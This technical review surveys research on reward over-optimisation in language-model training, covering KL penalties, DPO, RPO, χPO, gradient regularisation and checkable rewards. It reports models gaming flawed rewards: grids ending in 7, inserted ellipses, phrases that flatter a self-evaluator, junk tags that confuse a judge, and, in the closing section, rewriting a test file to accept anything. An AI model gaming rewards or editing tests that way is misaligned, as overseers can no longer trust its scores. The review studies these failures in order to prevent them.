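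Comparing PPO with PPO-ptx nearly tests what a likelihood loss adds to a KL penalty. However, the added text was general training data, which shows the model how people write but not how to answer the prompts used in reinforcement learning. A proper test would use reference answers to those prompts, include a run with the likelihood loss and no KL penalty, and measure how much the reward differs from readers' judgements.

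### Does the penalty only stop training early?

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), raise a doubt about the KL penalty. Collecting enough human judgements of quality would have been far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and used the large model to check whether quality had really improved.

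True quality rose at first and then fell while the measured reward was still rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true quality closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(A - B \log d)$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \exp(A/B - 1)$. By $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, the whole gain has gone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

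Most of Gao and colleagues' runs used no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, true quality still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, as stopping training early would. At any given distance, the penalised policies had a higher measured reward but no better true quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

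There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. In an idealised form of training, each step multiplies every output's probability by $\exp(\eta\, r(y))$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. After $t$ steps the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y) \exp(\eta t\, r(y))$. This is exactly the KL optimum with $\beta = 1/(\eta t)$, so weakening the penalty changes the optimal policy in the same way as training for longer without one.

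Gao and colleagues varied only the KL penalty, so their results don't show whether the doubt extends to the mixed loss. In the three-way example, the mixed loss does more than early stopping, because it makes $c$ rarer than it was at the start, and training on reward alone would not do that at any stopping point. But after a prefix that the references don't cover, the likelihood loss may do little except slow the drift, in which case the same criticism would apply.

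Later work suggests that the KL penalty can limit reward hacking more than Gao and colleagues found, if developers update its reference model during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested reference resets, which periodically replace the starting model in the penalty with the current policy. In theory, resets gain nothing over a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the optimum after $i$ rounds is the same as with the original reference model and a penalty coefficient of $\beta/i$.

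In practice resets did much better. On summaries of Reddit posts, again judged by a large reward model, a one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summary 62.2% of the time with an ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% of the time with resets. No fixed $\beta$ matched the result with resets. Two of the three other models tested also improved clearly, and the third stayed about level. So the quality of the text depends on the route that training takes towards the optimum, as well as on the optimum itself.

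### How a small flaw in the reward spreads

One argument for repairing the reward is that rewards are easily spoiled. Pang and colleagues turned Sudoku into a writing task in which the model receives the first 36 to 80 digits of a valid grid, row by row, and writes the rest. A computer can check every Sudoku answer, so the researchers always knew the true quality of the model's output.

The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. Pang and colleagues trained it on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid, and deliberately mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid. These 500 were the only grids in the data that ended in a 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids from the same kind of data. But when they gave it 1,000 invalid grids that ended in a 7, it classified all of them as valid.

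A generator trained by imitation on the grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of the puzzles correctly. With reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the completions were valid. About 85% ended in a 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct references. An error in one training example out of 2,000 had affected most of the output.

These runs included a KL penalty, and the optimum of the penalized objective multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Valid grids already earn nearly the full reward, so they should be at least as common at that optimum as before training. Unless the starting model's samples were much worse than its 74.7% suggests, training must have missed the optimum. That would not be surprising, because writing a 7 in the last cell works for every puzzle and is probably much faster to learn than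 valid completion, which needs different digits each time.

Pang and colleagues chose the $\beta$ that gave the highest validation reward, which is a bad way to set a safeguard against reward hacking because it favours values that let the policy hack. In one of their translation experiments, though, they fixed $\beta$ at 0.1. The reward there came from a model trained on experts' annotations to spot translation errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors, and the policy put ellipses into more than three quarters of its translations. BLEU never got above 21.0, against 23.1 for the likelihood-trained model. In another run the policy misused the word "conduct", writing that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

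BLEURT is a learned score whose training data contained almost no repetitive translations. When a translation model was trained with BLEURT as its reward, its translations of long sentences became more repetitive as the reward rose. Large values of $\beta$ did not fix this either.

Pang and colleagues argue that the choice of training algorithm is separate from whether bad text gets high reward. They are right about where the problem comes from, but the algorithm and $\beta$ still affect how much bad text the policy produces. They group mixing the losses, alternating between them, and the KL penalty as ways of pulling the policy towards the likelihood-trained model. All three depend on that model being good, and for some tasks it isn't, because references are scarce even though answers are easy to check. The fix they call effective is to keep collecting human judgements of the policy's latest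 outputs, so that the reward model can be trained on each exploit as it appears. These judgements are expensive, especially when the judges must be translators.

The formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much fresh judgements could help. They assume that $A$ and $B$ stay constant and that a new reward model is used in each of $k$ equal stages. The gain in quality at a total distance $d$ then increases by $B\,d \log k$. At the distance where a single reward model would have reached its peak, four stages would give about 2.4 times as much gain. This is a projection rather than an experimental result, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail if the stages become too short. Their experiments show more directly that larger reward models and more comparisons raise the true quality that a policy reaches.

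### Training with a corrected reward

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared a flawed reward with a perfect one in *(N, K)-Puzzle*. A small language model had to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, it could get 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6 by writing 4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8×3=24. Likelihood training brought the model to 43.5% accuracy. Further training on a reward that checked the arithmetic steadily improved the model without a KL penalty.

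With a learned reward model, accuracy dropped quickly to zero when nothing constrained the policy. The reward model gave 6.0 points to one correct solution, but it also gave 3.3 to a solution that reached 22 instead of 24, because every step in it was correct. Zhang and colleagues tried a KL penalty, but it was either so strong that it blocked learning or too weak to prevent the decline.

They replaced it with a rule very close to the plausibility argument. If any token in an output fell outside the most likely tokens making up 95% of the starting model's probability at that point, the whole output received a large negative reward. Accuracy improved for the first 2,500 steps, then fell below its starting level. The policy had learned to produce wrong solutions made entirely of plausible tokens. This is easy in arithmetic, where nearly any digit is plausible, but the result is a warning that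 plausibility may offer limited protection when the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A perfect reward is rarely available, but a small amount of ground truth may help considerably. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on grade-school maths problems without giving it the answers. The same model evaluated each solution by answering the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgements of four different evaluators did not prevent the collapse.

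Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 10% of the evaluator's prompts, and it slipped only slightly when they included it in 1%. They put the ground truth into the reward instead of the loss, and they used only final answers, which are much easier to obtain than written solutions.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that 1% is enough because the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, because it heavily penalizes a solution that fails even a rare check. Suppose an honest solution gets a "Yes" with probability 0.9, and a fraudulent one gets 0.99 normally but one in a million when the evaluator can see the answer. Averaged over all prompts, the honest solution gets the higher reward, about −0.11 compared with −0.15. If the reward were the plain probability, the fraudulent solution would get the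 higher reward, 0.98 compared with 0.90.

But an evaluator can be fooled even when it is given the correct answer, so including ground truth in the reward helps only if the evaluator uses it well. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a small judge model saw the true answer to each maths problem and scored the policy's solution from 1 to 5. The policy learned to confuse the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags.

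Developers can also remove a known flaw from a reward model. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks the length of an answer and one that is as uncorrelated with length as possible, then discards the length output before reinforcement learning. At the same answer length, policies trained on the remaining output scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the latter were given more tuning and an explicit length penalty. This works because length is easy to measure and developers know to look for it, but it would not have caught a flaw that nobody was looking for, such as the ellipses.

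Even a reward with no false parts can mislead a policy. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) added up three rewards for maths solutions, one each for a correct answer, the right format and a reasonable length. In five training steps the total rose from 1.45 to 1.97, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. Short, tidy, wrong answers earned two of the three points and were easier to learn. Accuracy improved when they shifted weight during training towards whichever reward was lagging. On average over three test sets, a four-billion-parameter model scored 60.7% with shifting weights and 37.5% with fixed ones, compared with 55.9% before training. However, shifting the weights worsened compliance with the format and length rules.

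### Avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward as it is and try to keep the policy out of the places where it is wrong. Their idea is that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the output causes a large change in reward. If true quality changes smoothly, a very sharp peak must be an error in the reward. Gradient regularisation steers training away from such peaks by penalising the squared size of the reward gradient:

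$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \lambda\, \lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

$J(\theta)$ is the expected reward, as before, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy can move far from its starting model as long as it ends up in a flat region. In their experiments, the gradient grew when reward hacking began and shrank late in each round of reference resets. They think this shrinking is why resets work.

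The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths problems for two policy sizes, with either the judge model or a fixed rule supplying the reward.

| Training | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

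With the judge as the reward, the larger policy did very badly without a safeguard, and the KL penalty prevented this. With the rule, which is much harder to exploit, the KL penalty did not help and lowered the smaller policy's score by about eight points. Ackermann and colleagues note that several developers have dropped the penalty for rewards of this kind. Gradient regularisation did best in all four columns.

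It also did best on general instructions, where a three-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answer 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no safeguard. That result is weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward and judged the final answers, so a policy that exploited those preferences would still have scored well.

These comparisons don't include a likelihood loss, so they can't show whether training on references would have done as well. The theory also assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete, so "a small change" has a less clear meaning. A more practical worry is that some exploits may not be sharp. If a reward favors long answers, for example, adding or removing a sentence might hardly change the score. Ackermann and colleagues saw no such case in their experiments, but they warn that their method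 could lead the policy directly to a broad, flat error in the reward.

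## Whether an imitation loss limits over-optimisation of a learned preference reward

An imitation loss is needed more with a learned preference reward than with the overlap scores used in most experiments on the mixed loss, because overlap scores already reward a model for resembling the reference output. The theoretical case for adding one is also stronger. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives a preference loss plus a likelihood loss from the principle that a policy should do well even under the worst-case error in the learned reward. The paper's experiments are less convincing than its derivation, because the gains are small and no experiment measures over-optimisation directly.

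### What comparisons leave open

Most work on learned preference rewards assumes the Bradley–Terry model, where the chance that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and when the rewards differ by 1, the output with the higher reward has a 73% chance. The reward function is trained to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

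Training on human comparisons constrains the learned reward only for responses like the ones people compared. Suppose every comparison was between answers of a few hundred words. A reward function that gives a 5,000-word answer a very high score fits the data exactly as well as one that gives it a very low score, and which one training finds depends on how the network generalises. An error in that score does no harm as long as the policy never writes such answers. But reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, and some of the many unconstrained scores will be far too high.

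Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting. The problem arises because the preference data don't show what people would have thought of responses they never saw.

### Direct preference optimisation

Developers used to train a reward model first and a policy second. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does both at once. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving that formula for the reward gives

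$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and one can read that reward off its probabilities. The term with $Z$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two rewards are subtracted. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss for each pair, with $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

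$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)} \right)$$

Training needs only a fixed set of response pairs, not a separate reward model or samples from the policy. The chosen response in each pair can serve as a reference output, though it was only the better of the two.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives each response a probability of 0.4, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.002. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, although the model now writes the chosen response half as often. About 80% of the probability is now on responses that appear in no comparison.

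### Three responses and one comparison

Liu and colleagues illustrate the danger with three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The only data are one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Starting model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| One policy with the lowest DPO loss | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The only policy with the lowest loss after adding a likelihood loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

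Here the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta)$. It reaches its minimum when $\pi(b) = 0$, for any $\pi(a) > 0$, so a policy that writes the worst response half the time can minimise the loss even though it is worse than the starting model. Adding $-\log \pi(a)$ with any positive weight leaves a single minimum, where the policy always writes $a$.

The KL penalty built into DPO doesn't help, and changing $\beta$ doesn't change the solutions. A single comparison between $a$ and $b$, with no contrary evidence, is consistent with an infinite reward gap between them, which no finite penalty can offset.

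The example shows what the loss permits, but training may behave differently. If the three responses had independent logits, each DPO update would raise the logit of $a$, lower that of $b$ by the same amount and leave that of $c$ unchanged. The probability of $c$ would then shrink from 0.10 towards zero as the logit of $a$ grew, and plain DPO would reach the good solution.

In a real model, the same weights produce all the responses. A chosen and a rejected answer often share most of their words, so an update that lowers the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other. Liu and colleagues report that the log-probability of chosen responses falls steadily during DPO training.

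### A likelihood loss from the least favourable reward

The derivation of the likelihood loss begins with a game between a policy and a reward function:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[ r(y) - r(y_b) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \right] + L_D(r) \right\}$$

The policy $\pi$ generates $y$, and $y_b$ is drawn from a fixed baseline distribution, which is needed because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. $L_D(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences, so it is large when $r$ fits the comparisons badly. For each policy, the inner minimum selects the reward function under which the policy does worst without fitting the data too badly, and $\eta$ sets how much misfit is acceptable. The outer maximum selects the policy with the best worst case.

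A policy that writes $c$ half the time does badly in this game. No comparison involves $c$, so the reward for $c$ can drop as low as the class of reward functions allows without worsening the fit to the comparisons.

Searching all reward functions for every candidate policy would be infeasible with a language model, but three steps reduce the game to an ordinary loss.

First, swap the order, so that the reward function comes first and the policy responds to it. Second, use the known answer to the policy's problem. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the KL-penalised optimum, and its reward minus the penalty equals $\beta \log Z$. Only the choice of reward is left:

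$$\min_r \left\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \beta \log Z - r(y_b) \right] + L_D(r) \right\}$$

Third, write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does. The $\log Z$ terms cancel, $L_D$ becomes the DPO loss, and apart from a constant the result is

$$L_{RPO} = L_{DPO} + \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[ -\log \pi(y_b) \right]$$

Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline, which makes the last term a likelihood loss on those responses. They call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). It adds almost no computation, since DPO already calculates the log-probabilities of the chosen responses.

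A reward function that scores the policy poorly relative to the chosen responses must rate those responses highly, and a policy that is optimal for such a reward generates them often. Unlike the argument about plausible exploration, this argument does not depend on what the policy samples.

Liu and colleagues also explain why DPO's KL penalty can't replace the likelihood loss. On any one pair, $\beta$ changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, which always favours raising the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's. The likelihood loss adds a gradient term that raises the chosen response's likelihood and doesn't depend on the rejected response.

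### What the theorem promises

The accompanying theorem bounds how far the resulting policy's true expected reward can fall below that of any competing policy covered by the comparisons. Coverage means roughly that a reward function that is accurate on the compared pairs must also be accurate on the competing policy's responses. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the reward functions under consideration and that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $R$. The data don't have to cover every policy, so the bound can hold even if the learned reward is arbitrarily wrong on responses that nobody compared.

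With $N$ comparisons, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ if $\eta$ and $\beta$ shrink at the same rate. The bound also contains the factor $(1 + e^R)^2$, which is about 14 for a reward range $R$ of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. Huang and colleagues consider this kind of exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, people prefer the better response in 99.3% of comparisons when the reward gap is 5 and in 99.8% when it is 6, so the two gaps are hard to tell apart.

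With realistic amounts of data, the bound can be too loose to guarantee anything. With 60,000 comparisons and a reward range of 5, the bound on a policy's shortfall exceeds 50 even if every other factor takes its most favourable value, yet no policy can fall short by more than 5. The theorem is better read as support for the form of the loss than as a guarantee about any trained model.

It also applies to the original game, before the swap. The swap requires the class of reward functions to be convex or nearly so, which roughly means that the average of two permitted reward functions is also permitted. Linear reward models meet this condition, but neural networks generally don't.

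### A counterexample without convexity

Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with a likelihood loss can fail when the condition doesn't hold. The core of their construction is one prompt with four responses and just two permitted reward functions, of which the first is true. With 1,000 comparisons, the numbers are:

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Reward under the rival function |
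|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First gamble | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| Second gamble | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Dud | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

There is at least a 6% chance that neither gamble appears in any comparison. In that case, the two reward functions fit the data equally well. Their optimal policies differ only in that the probabilities of the two gambles are swapped, so the likelihood loss can't distinguish them either. If training settles on the wrong policy with $\beta = 0.05$, that policy writes the second gamble about 96% of the time and earns an average true reward of about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for always giving the safe response.

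The original game avoids this because either gamble has a low worst-case reward over the two reward functions. After the swap, the policy has to be optimal for one of the two functions, so it has to gamble. If the average of the two functions were also permitted, each gamble would be worth 0.5, the same as the safe response, and the KL penalty would keep the policy mostly on the safe response.

Huang and colleagues conclude that adding the likelihood loss is not enough to prevent over-optimisation, which is a stronger claim than their counterexample supports. Its policy class contains only two policies, both risky, whereas a language model could also put nearly all its probability on the responses in the data, which the likelihood loss would favour. The counterexample removes the guarantee for neural networks but doesn't show that the loss fails on them. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) adds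 another small case, a choice among three responses, in which DPO with a likelihood loss of any weight ends up choosing uniformly at random and loses more than 0.2 in expected reward.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a stronger penalty on drift from the initial policy. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio $z = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ with $z + \log z$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, a KL penalty lets the optimal policy make a response up to $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, times as likely as it was at the start. Under χPO the limit is about 21 times, up to a constant factor, so a response that starts with a probability of 0.05% can reach only about 1%.

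### How much RPO improved on DPO

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about seven billion parameters. One was built on Mistral and trained on comparisons for about 60,000 prompts, and the other was built on Gemma and trained on a smaller dataset. They set $\eta$ to 0.005 for both. GPT-4 then compared responses from RPO and DPO on 150 held-out prompts per model, and preferred RPO 56.0% of the time for the Mistral model and 54.0% for the Gemma model.

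The sampling error of a win rate on 150 prompts is about $\sqrt{0.25/150}$, or 4.1 percentage points. The two results are therefore 1.5 and 1.0 standard errors above an even split, and either could easily be chance. Pooling them gives 55.0% with an error of 2.9 points, which is suggestive but still inconclusive. (Ties would make these errors somewhat smaller.)

Results on two public chat benchmarks support the same conclusion. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's own answers. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

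| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 17.27% | 21.01% | 13.69% | 13.85% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

The Mistral gains on AlpacaEval are large enough to matter if they are real. A plain win rate near 20% on 805 questions has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the 3.7-point gain probably isn't noise from the choice of questions. The Gemma gains of under 0.2 points are negligible. Training results also vary from run to run, and the listed settings include only one random seed.

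The small weight may explain the small effect. At the start of training, the DPO gradient raises the likelihood of the chosen response with a weight of $\beta/2$, while the likelihood loss in the RPO formula adds $0.005\beta$, or 1% as much. DPO's weight shrinks as the model learns to separate a pair, while the likelihood loss's weight stays constant, but the two weights become equal only once the model's implied preference for the chosen response reaches 99.5%.

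*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 on the likelihood loss, with the DPO loss weighted at 1, and got its best AlpacaEval 2.0 score at 0.03. That weight is equivalent to a $\gamma$ of about 0.97 in the mixed loss. When training began, the likelihood loss was about 6% of the DPO loss at a weight of 0.03, and the two were about equal at 0.5.

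*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also found that RPO improved on DPO, starting from Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model. Both beat a policy trained with PPO, the sampling-based method behind InstructGPT. The PPO policy severely over-optimised its reward model. But comparing finished models doesn't show whether RPO did better because it limited over-optimisation or because it learned more from the same data.

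### Log-probability as evidence

Liu and colleagues' evidence on over-optimisation is the log-probability of the chosen responses, which fell during DPO training and stayed notably higher with RPO. RPO's likelihood loss directly increases this log-probability, so it would have stayed higher almost regardless of whether RPO limited over-optimisation.

Their defence is that a policy's probabilities reveal its implied reward. If the policy overrates a bad response, that response becomes more probable and good responses must become less probable, so a fall in the probability of the chosen responses is a sign of over-optimisation. This is a fair reason to worry about the fall under DPO, but not to trust the recovery under RPO, because the added loss raises that probability directly, whether or not it reduces over-optimisation. The fall is also ambiguous, since the probability may have moved to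 better responses or to paraphrases of the chosen one.

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the link between log-probability and quality is unreliable. Raising the probability of the better responses did not consistently raise a model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the best models did not have the widest gap in probability between better and worse responses. The paper describes the likelihood loss as a way to control the probability of the better responses, but warns that pushing this probability too high can make a model's answers worse.

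### Following quality through training

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, and recommends using another measure to decide when to stop training. A proper test of over-optimisation would track the policy's quality throughout training and look for the point where it starts to fall.

Huang and colleagues did this for DPO and χPO. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and averaged three runs. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline after one, two and four passes through the data.

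| Method and drift penalty | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| χPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | 56.5% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.005$ | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| χPO, $\beta = 0.005$ | 50.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% |

After a single pass at the usual penalty strength of 0.05, DPO and χPO perform about equally well. With more training or a weaker penalty, DPO gets much worse, while χPO mostly holds up. This is good evidence that DPO over-optimises even though it never samples, and that a different drift penalty can limit this. The experiment doesn't include DPO with a likelihood loss, so it doesn't test the theoretical criticism of RPO.

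RPO's advantage over DPO would probably be easiest to see in the same conditions. Its published gains come from one or two training passes, after which DPO may not have over-optimised much. If the likelihood loss limits over-optimisation, the gap should be wider after four passes, but if it is still only a few points, the loss helps in some other way.

A simulated judge would make such a test cheap. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses Gao and colleagues' set-up for DPO-style methods, with an eight-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and three values of $\beta$. With a similar set-up, researchers could add the likelihood loss at several weights, score the policy at regular intervals and see whether the score peaks later or falls more gently. They would also need to compare policies at the same distance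 from the starting model, to rule out that the extra loss only slows training.

### Fresh pairs in every round

The largest measured benefit of adding a likelihood loss to DPO is in mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school problems. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, trained on the pairs, and repeated the process with the new model. Their loss is the DPO loss plus the likelihood loss on the correct solution divided by that solution's length, with the two parts weighted equally ($\gamma = 0.5$).

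| Training, first round | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Likelihood loss on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after likelihood training on the correct solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO and likelihood loss together | 73.1% |

Three more rounds with both losses raised accuracy to 81.6%. Likelihood training before DPO didn't help, so the benefit came from keeping the likelihood loss during preference training, which is consistent with the argument for mixing the two losses.

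The log-probabilities suggest how the two losses complement each other. Likelihood training alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of right ones, presumably because they share so much wording. DPO alone widened the gap between them but made the right solutions less probable. Training with both losses made the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Unlike the RPO experiments, this one also measured accuracy, so the log-probabilities help to explain an improvement that was measured separately.

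Pang and colleagues' result isn't evidence about a flawed learned reward, though. The training labels and the test both came from checking final answers, so the model had no gap between measured and true quality to exploit. The "references" were also mostly the model's own correct solutions, so the loss kept the policy close to those more than to human writing. Human-written solutions were added mainly so that every problem had at least one reference.

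The added loss doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added the same kind of loss to several rounds of DPO on mathematics and got worse results. It attributes this to the loss making the model's outputs collapse onto fewer possibilities, and suggests that the loss helps mainly when earlier likelihood training was too short. Its best model had three passes of such training before DPO. The suggestion about short training doesn't easily account for Pang and colleagues' result, where a model with prior likelihood training gained almost 13 points from the added loss, though that model's single round of training on self-written solutions may have been too short.

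When Meta trained its Llama 3 models with DPO in 2024, it also added a likelihood term on the chosen responses to keep training stable. That is a good reason to use the term, but stability is a separate benefit from protection against a flawed reward.

### What carries over to policies that sample

A bad response gains probability differently under the mixed loss than under DPO, because the mixed loss trains a policy on its own samples, whereas DPO uses only recorded pairs. In the three-response example, $c$ gains probability under DPO because nothing in the data lowers it. In reinforcement learning, the policy samples $c$, the reward model scores it, and a score that is too high raises its probability. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* treats these as separate problems and describes the over-optimisation of DPO as overfitting to the training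 pairs.

The difference affects how much imitation a policy needs. With DPO, the likelihood loss in the example only has to break a tie, so any positive weight is enough. Now suppose that a reward model correctly gives $a$ a reward of 1 but wrongly gives $c$ 1.5, and that the policy trains on its own samples. Once the policy writes $a$ nearly all the time, $c$ has an advantage of 0.5. By the threshold for rare exploits derived earlier, $c$ then becomes more likely whenever $\gamma$ is above 2/3. The likelihood loss has to outweigh the error in the reward, whose size nobody knows in advance. A weight as small as the one in the RPO experiments would offer almost no protection.

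The theory does carry over, but it changes the reward model instead of the policy's loss. Before its last step, the derivation minimises $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta \log Z - r(y_b)] + L_D(r)$, which is a loss for training a reward model. The extra term, weighted by $\eta$, raises the reward of the chosen responses and lowers the reward of responses that the best policy for the current reward would write. A developer could train a reward model with this loss and then run ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward model would resemble the discriminator that Chaffin and colleagues used for captions, which learned to tell human text from the policy's own.

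In DPO, the policy also defines the reward, so a likelihood loss on the policy corrects the reward too. When the reward model is separate, as it is with the mixed loss, adding a likelihood loss to the policy's training doesn't correct the reward model's errors. The theorem doesn't cover this case.

If people can judge the policy's new outputs during training, subtracting the likelihood term may even be better in theory than adding it. Huang and colleagues note, with some surprise, that an algorithm that collects fresh preferences and *subtracts* this term has good guarantees without any convexity condition. Subtracting the term drives the policy towards responses that the data don't cover. People then judge those responses, so if the reward for $c$ is inflated, the new data soon include a comparison that $c$ loses.

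An imitation loss is therefore most useful when no new human judgements are being collected. This is the case in reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. The policy keeps generating new samples, but the same model scores all of them, so they add no information about what people prefer.

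## Whether demonstrations help when the reward checks the answer

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward with a mechanical check of the answer. They then use demonstrations (reference outputs with worked solutions) mainly to help a model that rarely finds a correct answer by itself. Two prominent methods for adding demonstrations raised accuracy on mathematics, but their evaluations didn't measure reward hacking. In experiments that did, a small share of bad demonstrations made hacking far more common, while a discriminator trained on demonstrations almost eliminated it.

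### Training on a pass or a fail

A checkable reward is often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, popularised training on such rewards.

The experiments below mostly use GRPO, a policy-gradient method in which the policy generates several solutions to the same problem and their average reward serves as the baseline. If two of eight solutions pass, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. (The original method also divides the advantages by their standard deviation.) If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

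Hacking here means passing the check without solving the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures it in a simple environment where the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one Python file for its solution and another containing the test, and it returns both. It can write a correct expression or rewrite the test to accept anything. Both earn full reward, because the reward depends only on running the returned files. The researchers also check each expression against the original problem, and they count an output as a hack if it passes the returned test but fails this second check.

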